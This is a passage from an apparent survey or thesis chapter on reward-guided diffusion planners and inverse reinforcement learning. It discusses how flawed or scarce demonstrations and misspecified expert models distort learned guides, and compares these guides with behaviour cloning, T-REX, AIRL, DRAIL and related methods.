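One way recent planners reduce these errors is to change the random noise from which denoising starts. *Prior-Guided Diffusion Planning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns a Gaussian distribution of starting noise that leads to valuable plans, and penalises the distribution for moving away from recorded behaviour. The penalty is easy to calculate for a Gaussian, and the denoising steps need no reward gradient.

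*Accelerating Diffusion Planners in Offline RL via Reward-Aware Consistency Trajectory Distillation* (2025) trains a new planner to imitate a diffusion planner and to generate plans with high predicted rewards in a single denoising step, so the reward model scores clean plans instead of noisy ones. The method scored 9.7% higher than the previous best and ran up to 142 times faster than comparable diffusion planners. But the new planner is trained directly to raise the predicted reward, so an error in the reward model could still move its plans away from the optimum.

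*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (2025) trains a second score function on data reweighted by reward and combines it with the ordinary one. Both can be reused at any guidance strength. The paper analyses when guidance improves an average of exponentiated rewards. That analysis takes the reward as given, so if the reward is wrong, guidance may improve the wrong quantity.

An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, leave the plan alone and use value estimates only to choose the action that carries it out. Their planner proposes the next state, and several actions may lead there. If $p_I$ is the distribution of recorded actions that lead to the planned state, $p_B$ the distribution of all recorded actions in the current state, and $p_Q$ a policy trained to favour valuable actions, the new distribution is

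$$p^*(a) \;\propto\; p_I(a)\,\frac{p_Q(a)}{p_B(a)}.$$

For example, suppose two actions are equally common in the recordings and lead to the planned state equally often. If the value-trained policy chooses the first action 80% of the time, so does the combined policy. If the second action instead almost never leads to the planned state, the combined policy will rarely choose it, however valuable it seems.

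An and Zhou report better average performance than the planner alone on locomotion and two kinds of maze. They note that adding the scores of noisy actions doesn't generally give the exact score for the combined distribution, so their sampler takes extra correction steps. With this design, an overestimated value can change which action the agent takes towards the next planned state, but not the plan itself.

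## How do flaws in the demonstrations reach the planner?

Some errors in a guide come from the expert's demonstrations. A demonstrator may make a mistake, perform the task badly, visit too little of the environment, or have a bias that the learner wrongly treats as a preference. In Oliveira's large-maze experiment, the demonstrations had a more unusual flaw. They included movements that the ball could not make.

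### Demonstrations with the wrong physics

For the large maze, Oliveira kept the U-Maze reward, $5x + 5y$, which is highest in the bottom right corner. The base planner learned from 1,062 unlabelled trajectories of 384 steps each. Oliveira meant to steer it with the true reward and record the rollouts as demonstrations. But none of the rollouts shown reached the corner, and many got stuck in the part of the maze where they started. Fixing the goal by inpainting didn't get the ball there either.

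Oliveira therefore used plans as demonstrations. With the corner fixed as the goal, the planner filled in a route from each of eight starting points. All eight plans reached the corner, two after a slight delay. The plans had 380 steps each, which gave a total of 304 ten-step pieces for training the same three guides as before. The baselines learned from the same plans.

The table shows averages and standard deviations over 32 rollouts. The gap is the difference between the unguided planner and the planner guided by the true reward.

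| Method | True return | Gap closed | ERC distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base planner, no guide | 14,156 ± 3,850 | 0% | – | – |
| Guided by the true reward | 22,694 ± 4,109 | 100% | – | – |
| Learned guide, squared error | 14,640 ± 4,368 | 6% | 0.662 | 0.12 |
| Learned guide, Gaussian MMD | 16,150 ± 5,150 | 23% | 0.653 | 0.15 |
| Learned guide, Matérn MMD | 14,958 ± 5,276 | 9% | 0.663 | 0.12 |
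| Behaviour cloning | 17,917 ± 4,074 | 44% | – | – |
| GAIL | 16,616 ± 3,507 | 29% | – | – |
| AIRL | 18,575 ± 5,033 | 52% | 0.696 | 0.03 |

If the rollouts are independent, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of roughly 1,100. The Gaussian guide's gain of about 2,000 is therefore weak evidence of improvement at best, and the other two guides may have had no effect. The returns vary widely, partly because they depend heavily on the starting point and partly because the same start could lead to a stuck ball in one run and near success in the next. The correlations come from 100 trajectories, and none is clearly different from zero.

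To test how accurately the planner modelled the maze, Oliveira generated plans from 500 points spread evenly across it, took each plan's first action in the real environment, and compared the resulting state with the planned one. The error was largest in the bottom right corner, which the training trajectories rarely reached. It was also large in several places where rollouts got stuck, some of which were starting points for the demonstrations.

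Oliveira also compared planned and real transitions at every step of 500 plans. Apart from an unexplained spike near step 30, the error stayed fairly stable for about 225 steps and then grew over the last 150. The first step was less accurate than any of the next two dozen, which matters for rollouts because a planner that replans after every action uses only the first step of each plan. The less accurate first step may also help explain why Janner and colleagues succeeded in the same benchmark's large maze by following one sampled route to the end.

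The demonstrations thus contained impossible movements, especially near the goal. Oliveira hypothesizes that these movements caused the poor learning. Testing this hypothesis would require training the same guides on clean demonstrations, which Oliveira did not have.

The results only partly support the hypothesis. Every method that learned from the plans performed much worse than the planner guided by the true reward, as expected if the plans were misleading. But behaviour cloning and AIRL closed about half of the gap with the same plans. AIRL may have benefited from practising in the real maze, where it could find out which actions work, an advantage that behaviour cloning lacked.

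Bad physics in the demonstrations should do little harm to the guides if it is equally common in the plans that training compares with the demonstrations. The same base planner produced both, so both contain impossible movements, but cutting the demonstrations into pieces makes the comparison uneven. A piece from late in a plan contains the larger errors found there, but training compares it with the first ten steps of a new plan. About 40% of the pieces come from the last 150 steps. To match them, the guide has to push plans towards movements that the ball cannot make.

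Other causes are possible. The loss covers only ten of the 384 planned steps, and the training gradient passes through 256 denoising steps, four times as many as in the U-Maze. The correlations may also be low because Oliveira produced the demonstrations by fixing their last state, not by using the reward $5x + 5y$. The demonstrations fit a reward for ending in the corner just as well, and the returns from such a reward need not correlate strongly with those from $5x + 5y$.

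### Which flaws does guidance amplify?

The ideal guide is the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probabilities to the base planner's. Any flaw that distorts the expert's probabilities therefore directly distorts the guide, and the ratio helps to predict the effect.

Suppose 20% of the demonstrations are ordinary base behaviour, perhaps because someone mixed up two sets of recordings. If a trajectory's ratio under the clean expert is $w$, its ratio in the contaminated data is $0.8w + 0.2$.

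| Clean ratio | Contaminated ratio | Clean guide | Contaminated guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | −2.30 | −1.27 |
| 0.01 | 0.208 | −4.61 | −1.57 |
| 0.0001 | 0.20008 | −9.21 | −1.61 |

The trajectories stay in the same order, and the guide still boosts good ones almost as strongly. But the penalties shrink, because no ratio can fall below 0.2. The expert avoids the trajectory in the last row a hundred times more strictly than the one above it, but the contaminated guide gives them almost the same penalty. With this guide, a planner would produce a behaviour at a fifth of its base rate even when the expert nearly always avoids it.

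A larger guidance scale only partly compensates. At a scale of 2, the contaminated ratio of 0.208 falls to 0.043, which is still too high, and the ratio of 4.2 rises to 17.6, far above the correct value of 5.

The guide can pull plans more strongly towards an error than towards good behaviour that is far more common in the demonstrations, if the base planner rarely makes that error. Suppose the base planner makes an error with probability 0.001, but the error fills 5% of the demonstrations. The ratio of its share of the demonstrations to its probability under the base planner is 50. Good behaviour that fills 90% of the demonstrations and has a probability of 0.1 under the base planner has a ratio of only 9.

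| Guidance scale | Good behaviour | The rare error | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 58% | 1.4% | 41% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% | less than 0.1% |
| 3 | 37% | 63% | less than 0.1% |

At a guidance scale of 1, the planner reproduces the demonstrations, including their mistakes. At higher scales, it makes those mistakes more often, because the learned reward is higher for them than for good behaviour. Raising the scale to suppress the base planner's poor behaviour would therefore work, but it would also produce more of the expert's errors.

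The most dangerous mistakes are therefore those the expert makes more often than the base planner. If both make the same error 5% of the time, the ratio of their probabilities is 1 and the guide has no effect on that error. This comparison can keep some of the expert's bad habits out of the inferred reward if the base planner shares them.

### Too few demonstrations

With little data, the learner cannot estimate the expert's probabilities accurately enough to calculate these ratios. If an expert never takes a certain route in eight independent demonstrations, the expert could still take it up to 31% of the time, at 95% confidence. With 100 demonstrations, this limit falls to 3%. If the base planner takes the route 30% of the time, the learner cannot tell from those eight demonstrations whether the expert avoids it or takes it just as often.

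A rare mistake can also look like a habit. A mistake that the expert makes in 1% of demonstrations has an 8% chance of appearing in at least one of eight. If it appears once, it makes up 12.5% of the data, so its estimated ratio is 12.5 times too high. Cutting the demonstrations into pieces doesn't solve this, because Oliveira's 304 pieces still came from only eight routes.

Fewer demonstrations also leave more of the maze uncovered. The learned reward is least reliable in these uncovered areas, and small execution errors can carry the ball into them.

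### Biases that look like preferences

Collecting more demonstrations reduces the effect of random mistakes, but an expert with a systematic bias repeats the same mistake. The soft-optimal model treats frequent choices as valuable, so more data can make the learner more confident in the wrong reward.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of an expert in a grid who looks at most four steps ahead. One reward lies near the start and another lies beyond that range, so the expert goes to the nearer one. A learner who assumes a soft-optimal expert concludes that the nearer reward must be worth almost as much as the farther one, or more, although the expert never considered the farther one.

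The paper compares the effects of this kind of wrong assumption and of irrationality itself, in random environments and in a simulated car. When the learner knew what kind of irrational expert it was observing, the irrationality sometimes hindered inference and sometimes helped. Assuming a soft-optimal expert in every case did far more harm than the differences between kinds of irrationality, so a biased expert can be informative only if the learner knows the bias.

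Could the learner infer the bias and the reward together? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot separate them. They describe an agent by a reward and a decision procedure that turns the reward into a policy. For any policy and any reward, there is a decision procedure that connects the two. If the ball always rolls to the bottom right corner, its behaviour has at least three explanations:

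- It wants to reach the corner and chooses well.
- It wants to avoid the corner and always chooses the worst action.
- It wants nothing and rolls to the corner regardless of any reward.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't show which explanation is right, because each can also account for the new behaviour. In the worst case, an agent that follows the inferred reward has at least half the maximum possible regret.

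Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the odd ones. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the decision procedure. Reversing both adds very little to that program, so the second explanation is about as simple as the first. The third is little longer than a description of the policy itself, which makes it simpler than a realistic account of human biases and goals. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

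Guide-learning methods avoid the problem by fixing the decision procedure in advance. Oliveira, like Nuti and colleagues, assumes a sampler that moves up the reward's gradient, which rules out the reversed reward. But the demonstrations cannot confirm this assumption about the expert. The learned guide is the reward that would make this sampler act like the expert, so it matches the expert's own goal only if the expert makes decisions in a similar way.

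### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Some errors in the model of the expert are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when a reward learned under a wrong model still has the same optimal policies as the true reward, or ranks all policies in the same order. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any error in the learned reward comes from the model.

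A wrong assumption about the expert's temperature does not change how the learner ranks actions. Suppose an expert chooses one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the learner assumes a temperature of 1 when the true value is 2, it estimates a value difference of 1.39 instead of 2.77. Every difference shrinks by the same factor, so a larger guidance scale can correct the error.

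The model of the expert can be much less accurate if the learner only has to find the right optimal policy. Skalse and Abate consider the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with the value it would have if the expert acted optimally afterwards. A learner using this model still finds a reward with the right optimal policies if the real expert gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. The exact relation between value and probability doesn't matter. But the right optimum isn't enough for a guided planner, as the example with three corners showed.

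If the reward is inferred by assuming a perfect expert, any departure from that assumption can lead to a reward with the wrong optimal policies. Any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can do the same under all the standard models of the expert.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) showed that an error in the assumed discount factor or transition rule, however small, can lead to a learned reward with a STARC distance of at least 0.5 from the true reward. The version of the distance used there runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the standardised rewards. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would lead to a similar reward.

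Potential shaping explains how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Suppose a shaping term uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 at one place in the maze. If the discount factor really is 0.9, the term leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If it is 0.91, the term no longer cancels completely:

$$0.9\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \big[0.91\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\big] - 0.01\,\Phi(s').$$

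The bracketed part is harmless shaping. The last part subtracts 10 every time the ball enters that place, which could easily outweigh a reward of 1 at the goal. Demonstrations alone don't rule out such a large potential. Preferring small rewards would make one less likely, and so would restricting the possible rewards in some other way, as long as the true reward is still among them.

A small error in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred preferences. If the expert's observed rate of choosing left falls from 50.1% to 49.9%, the inferred preference switches from left to right. It would take about a million observed choices to distinguish an expert who chooses left 50.1% of the time from one with no preference. Skalse and Abate prove that, without restrictions on the reward, no continuous model of the expert can guarantee that a small policy error leads to only a small STARC error.

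This reversal hardly affects a guided planner with a guidance scale of 1, because the two actions in the example differ in value by only 0.004. The STARC distance ignores the rewards' scale, so it counts the two rewards as opposites. The reversal would matter if someone amplified the preference, or if a perfect optimiser followed it.

### When small errors stay small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion under stronger assumptions. It describes the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measures the reward's error as the squared distance between the learned and true parameters.

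With continuous actions, an arbitrarily small difference between the assumed expert and the true one can produce an error more than half as large as the maximum. The proof uses an expert who differs from the assumed one only at the exact actions in the dataset. Real people are unlikely to have biases that fit the dataset so precisely.

Their positive result assumes that the true and assumed policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, raising the reward for an option must never make the expert less inclined to choose it. The expected error then satisfies

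$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the learned parameter, $\theta^*$ the true one, and $c$ measures the strength of the log-concavity. The right-hand side averages the divergence between the true policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$ over the states the expert visits. With $c=1$ and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.02, so a typical error is at most about 0.14.

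Hong and colleagues also bound this divergence for particular biases, such as short-sightedness. If the expert's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the assumed one is $\tilde\gamma$, the divergence is at most

$$\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|,$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ the largest reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, this gives 7.3. Even a policy that always takes the same action has a divergence of only 1.39 from one that chooses evenly among four. The bound shows that the effect disappears as the bias does, but says little about biases of realistic size.

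In experiments with three grid mazes, the learner had to infer the value of a distant goal from an expert who was short-sighted or underestimated how often moves go wrong. In a spacecraft-landing game, it had to infer the position of the landing pad. In both settings, the error in the inferred reward decreased smoothly as the learner's model of the expert became more accurate.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to copy the players and treated it as the true human policy. They then gradually shifted the policy assumed in reward learning from near-optimal play towards this copy. The error in the learned reward fell as the assumed policy got closer to the true one, with no sign that a small difference between the two could cause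 a large reward error.

In each of these experiments, however, the learner had to infer only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. A neural-network guide has thousands of parameters, and many different settings fit the same behaviour. The theorem assumes that one setting fits best. Skalse and Abate criticise both this assumption and the use of squared distance. The optimistic result therefore applies best when someone has already reduced the reward to a few meaningful unknowns. A flexible guide is closer to the unrestricted case, where small errors can grow.

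### Using information about quality

If someone can say which demonstrations are better, the learner no longer has to treat all of them as nearly optimal. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use rankings in a method called T-REX. It learns a reward that gives higher returns to better-ranked trajectories. For a pair in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss is

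$$-\log\frac{\exp \hat R(\tau_j)}{\exp \hat R(\tau_i)+\exp \hat R(\tau_j)}.$$

Suppose three poor demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, reach the goal in 60, 50 and 40 steps. A reward of −1 per step fits this ranking, and it would also give a higher total to a 20-step route that nobody demonstrated. A reward of zero everywhere fits any unranked demonstrations, but it does not fit this ranking.

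Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated robots. They saved an agent's policy at intervals during training, recorded one run from each, and kept only some of the worst runs, as few as nine in some tests. They ranked these runs by true return and trained the reward on 5,000 pairs of 50-step segments from them. They then trained a new agent on this reward with reinforcement learning. On these tasks and Atari games, the new agents often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

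T-REX thus needs ranked demonstrations and an environment or simulator for training the agent. In the robot tests, Brown and colleagues also gave the agent the benchmark's penalty for large joint forces, which is part of the true reward but did not make the robots run on its own.

Rankings could correct a guide that favours a rare mistake, as long as the person ranking the demonstrations recognises the mistake. But they don't determine the guidance scale. If the rankings are consistent, scaling up all the differences in return always lowers the loss. A difference of 1 between two returns gives a loss of 0.31, and a difference of 5 gives 0.007. The final scale therefore depends on when training stops and how the network is regularised. The reward is also learned from clean trajectories, so a planner that applies it to noisy ones would face the problems described in the previous section.

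*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduces D-REX, which needs no human rankings. It copies the demonstrator with behaviour cloning and adds increasing amounts of noise to the copy's behaviour. It ranks the noisier versions lower and trains a reward with T-REX. D-REX needs an environment in which to run the noisy policies, and it assumes that more noise always makes behaviour worse.

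*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) warns that this assumption may fail in complex tasks. A ball stuck against a wall, as in Oliveira's large maze, might do better with some noise because a random movement could free it. D-REX also cannot correct a consistent bias. If the demonstrator always goes to the wrong corner, noise makes the copy go there less often, so the ranking implies that the wrong corner is good. *Imitating the Imperfect* proposes inferring different levels of expertise from several people's demonstrations, without rankings. The method needs demonstrators of varying skill and continues learning in the environment after its offline stage.

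Weaker experts can also help if the learner knows how much weaker they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) analyses which rewards remain possible when the learner sees an optimal expert and others whose returns fall short by at most a known amount. Suppose the best expert goes left at a fork and a weaker one goes right, losing at most 1 by doing so. Going left must then be worth between 0 and 1 more than going right, whereas with the best expert alone it could be worth more by any amount. The extra demonstrations add nothing if the weaker expert also goes left, or if the limit is too loose to rule out any rewards. The learner also has to know which expert is best and how far the others can fall short, which it can't learn from demonstrations alone.

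### Correcting a diffusion model with a success signal

Recent robotics work suggests that a diffusion model trained on flawed demonstrations can still produce good behaviour. *EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) trains a diffusion policy on synthetic demonstrations, then freezes its denoising network. A second policy chooses the random noise from which denoising starts. It learns by reinforcement learning in thousands of parallel simulations, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise.

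For one group of tasks, a language model wrote scripts to control a simulated robot arm, and each script produced 1,000 demonstrations of its task. The table shows success rates over 1,024 attempts for three of the eight tasks.

| Task | Script | Diffusion policy alone | Diffusion policy with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a peach | 60.9% | 28.5% | 99.3% |
| Put an object in a closed drawer | 9.4% | 0.5% | 80.7% |
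| Place a strawberry in a bowl | 43.0% | 6.6% | 52.1% |

On these tasks, the diffusion policy alone was worse than the script it copied. Steering raised success well above the script's on the first two tasks and somewhat above it on the third. The demonstrations were still valuable, because an agent trained from the success signal without them succeeded less than 2% of the time on every task.

Another group of tasks had a flaw similar to Oliveira's. The robot had to insert parts into tight sockets, but the demonstrations were recordings of the parts being removed, played backwards. The forces during insertion differ from those during removal, so the reversed movements were physically inaccurate. The steered policy still succeeded about 91% of the time across nine assembly tasks. Adding small sideways movements to the recordings also made the unsteered diffusion policy more successful, probably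 because the recordings then covered more positions around the socket.

Bad physics in the demonstrations therefore needn't prevent good behaviour if the learner can practise and is told whether it succeeded. Oliveira's guides had neither practice nor that feedback. Steering the starting noise also keeps actions close to those the diffusion model has learned, and Xu, Gong and colleagues assume that expert behaviour lies within that range. If it doesn't, steering cannot produce it, even with a perfect success signal.

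## Does a learned guide do better than copying the expert?

Xu, Gong and colleagues trained robots with a success signal, and the robots outperformed the scripts they had learned from. A guide inferred from demonstrations alone has no such signal. If the guide is perfect, the planner behaves exactly like the expert, mistakes included. Behaviour cloning aims for the same result more directly, so learning a reward is worth the extra work only if it allows something that copying doesn't.

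### Turning up the guidance scale

In the earlier example with three trajectories, the base planner generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true returns are 0, 0.69 and 1.39. With an exact guide and a guidance scale of $\lambda$, the planner samples each trajectory in proportion to $p_B(\tau)\exp(\lambda R(\tau))$. The last column of the table shows the result when the guide undervalues C by 1, which gives B the highest estimated return.

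| Guidance scale | A | B | C | Average return, exact guide | Average return, faulty guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 26% | 32% | 42% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 10% | 24% | 65% | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1% | 8% | 91% | 1.32 | 0.74 |

At a guidance scale of 1, the exact guide reproduces the expert, who picks the worst trajectory about a quarter of the time. At a scale of 2, the planner chooses C, the best trajectory, 65% of the time instead of 42%, so it does better than the expert. In effect, it imitates a more consistent expert with the same preferences. If the real expert already chose C every time, raising the scale would not improve the results.

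The larger scale also magnifies errors. If the guide's estimate of the difference between two returns is off by $e$, the odds between those trajectories are wrong by a factor of $\exp(\lambda e)$. For an error of 1, that factor is 2.7 at a scale of 1 and 7.4 at a scale of 2. The error lowers the planner's average return by 0.21 at a scale of 1, 0.40 at a scale of 2 and 0.57 at a scale of 4. A perfect copy of the expert would match the expert's average return of 0.80. The planner can't reach that with the faulty guide at any scale, because very strong guidance makes it choose B every time, for a return of 0.69.

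Someone who has only demonstrations can't tell which of the last two columns applies, so raising the scale means assuming that the guide ranks the best trajectories correctly.

The same extrapolation is possible without fitting a reward, by subtracting a base planner's score from an expert planner's and adding twice the difference to the base planner's score. On clean trajectories, this also gives C a 65% share. Squaring the expert's probabilities, without using the base planner, gives C only 51%, because it amplifies the base planner's tendencies as well as the expert's preferences.

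On noisy trajectories, both methods are only approximate at scales other than 1. For example, if a noisy trajectory is equally likely to have come from A or C, doubling the exact guide gives 1.83, but the exact guide for doubled returns is 2.14.

### How good can a copy be?

When a reward is inferred from a fixed set of demonstrations, all its information about the expert comes from those demonstrations. Fitting the reward can lose some of that information, and steering the planner with the reward adds the sampler's errors. In Oliveira's experiments, behaviour cloning roughly matched the learned guides in the U-Maze and beat them in the large maze and on HalfCheetah.

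The usual objection to cloning is that its errors compound. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar states. Over $H$ steps, the chance that it leaves the expert's path is up to $H\varepsilon$. If the reward at each step is at most 1 and the clone never recovers, it can lose up to $H$ in reward by leaving the path, so the expected loss can reach $H^2\varepsilon$. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the expected loss can reach 10, out of a maximum total reward of 100.

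Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that this calculation is often too pessimistic. They assume that the expert's policy belongs to a known class $\Pi$ of candidates. The clone trains with log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. For an expert who never randomises, the expected shortfall is then at most of the order of

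$$\frac{R_{\text{tot}}\,\log|\Pi|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $R_{\text{tot}}$ is the largest possible return. The number of steps matters only through $R_{\text{tot}}$ and the size of the class.

A rough calculation shows why. If the same parameters determine the action at every step, all $nH$ recorded actions help to estimate them, and the error per step falls to about $\log|\Pi|/(nH)$. Over $H$ steps, the total error is then about $\log|\Pi|/n$, which doesn't depend on $H$. If each step has its own policy instead, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $H$, and so does the total error. The table shows how the bound grows with the number of steps.

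| Policy class | Return at most 1 in total | Reward up to 1 at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Shared parameters | no growth | $H$ |
| Separate policy for each step | $H$ | $H^2$ |

Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the policy class, no method can improve on this dependence, even one that can ask the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. They compare copying the expert with such methods, not with reward learning. If the expert randomises, the bound has an extra term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving that term takes four times as many demonstrations.

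If a demonstrator reacts to something missing from the recorded state, their policy falls outside the class, and more data won't fix that. The guarantee also depends on the number of demonstrations. For a class of a million policies, $\log|\Pi|$ is 13.8, so, ignoring constants, 1,000 demonstrations limit the shortfall to about 1.4% of the largest return. With eight demonstrations, the bound is larger than the largest return, so it guarantees nothing.

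The theorem also assumes that the clone acts in the expert's own environment. A learned reward is most likely to be more useful than a clone when the environment changes.

### Moving a reward to a new environment

Fu and colleagues tested this with AIRL in 2017 by changing the environment after the reward had been learned. In the first task, a point had to pass through an opening in a maze barrier to reach a goal, and they moved the opening to the other side. In the second, a simulated four-legged robot had to run forward, and they shrank and disabled its two front legs. They then used the fixed learned reward to train a new policy in each changed environment, and compared it with a GAIL policy transferred without retraining.

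| Method | Maze, opening moved | Robot, two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| New policy, true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy, AIRL reward on states only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy, AIRL reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL policy, transferred unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |

The state-only reward was the only one that transferred, as the theory predicts. In the maze, it was almost as good as the true reward. For the robot, it closed about half the gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward, so it did not capture the whole task.

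This success has been hard to repeat. Gleave and colleagues tested AIRL's state-only reward in a similar maze, and new policies trained on it did badly whether or not the wall had moved.

Another problem with a relative reward for short plans is that it includes the value of the last state, which depends on where the walls were when the reward was learned. If someone moves a wall, the guide could keep steering the ball towards a corridor that no longer leads to the goal. In a deterministic environment, an ideal guide for complete trajectories would still be right after the move.

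A learned reward transfers more easily to a new planner than to a new environment. The rewards that Nuti and colleagues fitted to low-performing planners also improved medium-performing ones. This is useful if a better base planner becomes available later, because nobody has to collect new demonstrations.

We can also add other goals to a learned reward. Suppose trajectory C now passes through an area that the ball should avoid, with a penalty of 2. Subtracting 2 from C's return changes the shares of A, B and C to 41%, 50% and 9%. The penalty must be in the same units as the learned return, which depend on how consistently the expert chose. But the same penalty can also guide a generative planner trained to copy the expert's trajectories, and produce exactly the same shares. The argument for a learned reward is stronger against a clone that outputs a single action, because that clone has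 no alternatives to reweight.

Demonstrations can't be cloned directly when they don't record the expert's actions. *Diffusion Reward* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses expert videos with this limitation. It trains a video diffusion model on them and rewards an agent when the model's predictions of the next frame vary little. The model should be more certain about what comes next when the recent frames look like expert behaviour.

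Huang and colleagues found that an earlier method based on a more obvious reward, the video's likelihood under the model, gave much lower rewards to expert videos from outside its training data, although the behaviour in them was just as good. Their own reward also worked for training agents on some unseen tasks. They report improvements over the best competing methods of 38% across seven gripper tasks and 35% across three tasks with a robotic hand. The agents also received a bonus for exploring and the true reward for success, so the gains don't come from the videos alone.

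### Practising with a learned reward

A policy cloned from fixed data is never trained on the consequences of its own mistakes. A learned reward lets an agent practise in the environment and learn to recover from mistakes without further help from the expert. *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces DRAIL, a method that uses a diffusion model to provide this reward.

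DRAIL is a version of GAIL in which the diffusion model serves as the classifier. It adds noise to a state-action pair and predicts that noise twice, once with the label "expert" and once with the label "agent". If $L^+$ and $L^-$ are the two prediction errors, the probability that the pair came from the expert is

$$D(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(L^+ - L^-\big)}.$$

The agent's reward is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which simplifies to $L^- - L^+$, so a pair gets a high reward if it is easier to denoise as expert behaviour than as the agent's own behaviour. The agent trains on this reward with PPO while the classifier keeps learning.

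Like the relative reward, this reward estimates a log ratio, but with the agent's current policy in place of the base planner. As the agent approaches the expert, the ideal ratio goes to 1 and the reward goes to zero everywhere. DRAIL's reward is therefore useful during training, but the finished reward may contain little that another planner could use. AIRL avoids this by explicitly including the current policy in its classifier.

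Lai and colleagues tested DRAIL on six tasks, with demonstrations ranging from five runs of a walking robot to 1,000 short trajectories of a four-legged robot. DRAIL matched or beat the best competing method on every task. On the walking task with five demonstrations, behaviour cloning beat all the other baselines, including GAIL. With one demonstration, cloning became unstable, while DRAIL still reached a return above 4,500.

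The advantage was clearer when conditions varied. In a task where a robot arm pushes a block to a target, Lai and colleagues doubled the random variation in the starting states and goals. DRAIL succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with about 79% for a diffusion policy that copied the expert. Only DRAIL could practise in the environment, so the comparison reflects practice as well as the quality of the reward.

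*DPAIL* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) reports less favourable results for DRAIL on demonstrations that mixed several strategies, such as running forwards and backwards. The table shows average scores over four locomotion tasks and two mazes. A score of 1 is roughly expert performance.

| Method | Practice in the environment | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, cloning only | no | 0.69 |
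| GAIL | yes | 0.66 |
| DRAIL | yes | 0.59 |
| DPAIL | yes | 0.83 |

GAIL and DRAIL learn from their own rollouts as well as the expert's demonstrations, but on average they did no better than a diffusion model trained only to copy the expert. Their policies sample actions from a single Gaussian, which suits one strategy better than several. DPAIL also learns from its own rollouts, but it uses a more flexible model, a diffusion model of trajectories similar to Diffuser. It trains this model to denoise the expert's trajectories better than the previous version did, and to denoise its own rollouts worse. It doesn't learn a separate reward.

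DPAIL beat the diffusion clone by the widest margin, 0.67 to 0.22, on a task where a four-legged robot had to reach one of eight places. In both mazes, the clone already scored above 0.9. Choi and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations on another task with a four-legged robot. DPAIL did better with few demonstrations, but the clone was about as good with 20. Practice therefore seems to make up for missing data and to help less as the data improve.

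Training an agent on a learned reward doesn't guarantee it will outperform a good copy of the expert either. For example, an agent trained on EnergyFlow's reward had the same success rate as the diffusion policy the reward came from.

### Steering towards states the expert would reach

Another way to use demonstrations is to guide a copy back towards the expert's states when it drifts away. Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuide*, do this for diffusion policies that control robot arms. Their method works as follows:

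1. Train a diffusion policy on 10 to 80 demonstrations of a task.
2. Run the policy in a simulator, and train a second model on these rollouts to predict the state that a short sequence of actions will lead to.
3. Divide the demonstrations into phases, such as reaching and lifting, and choose a set of typical expert states for each phase.
4. During denoising, estimate the finished actions, predict where they lead, and shift them to reduce the distance to the typical states of the current phase.
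5. Keep the guided rollouts that succeed, add them to the demonstrations, and train the policy again.

The guide in step 4 in effect rewards the planner for resembling the expert a moment later. It can correct a mistake, but it can't give a higher reward to a better route that the expert never took. The method also needs a simulator and a success-or-failure signal at the end of each rollout.

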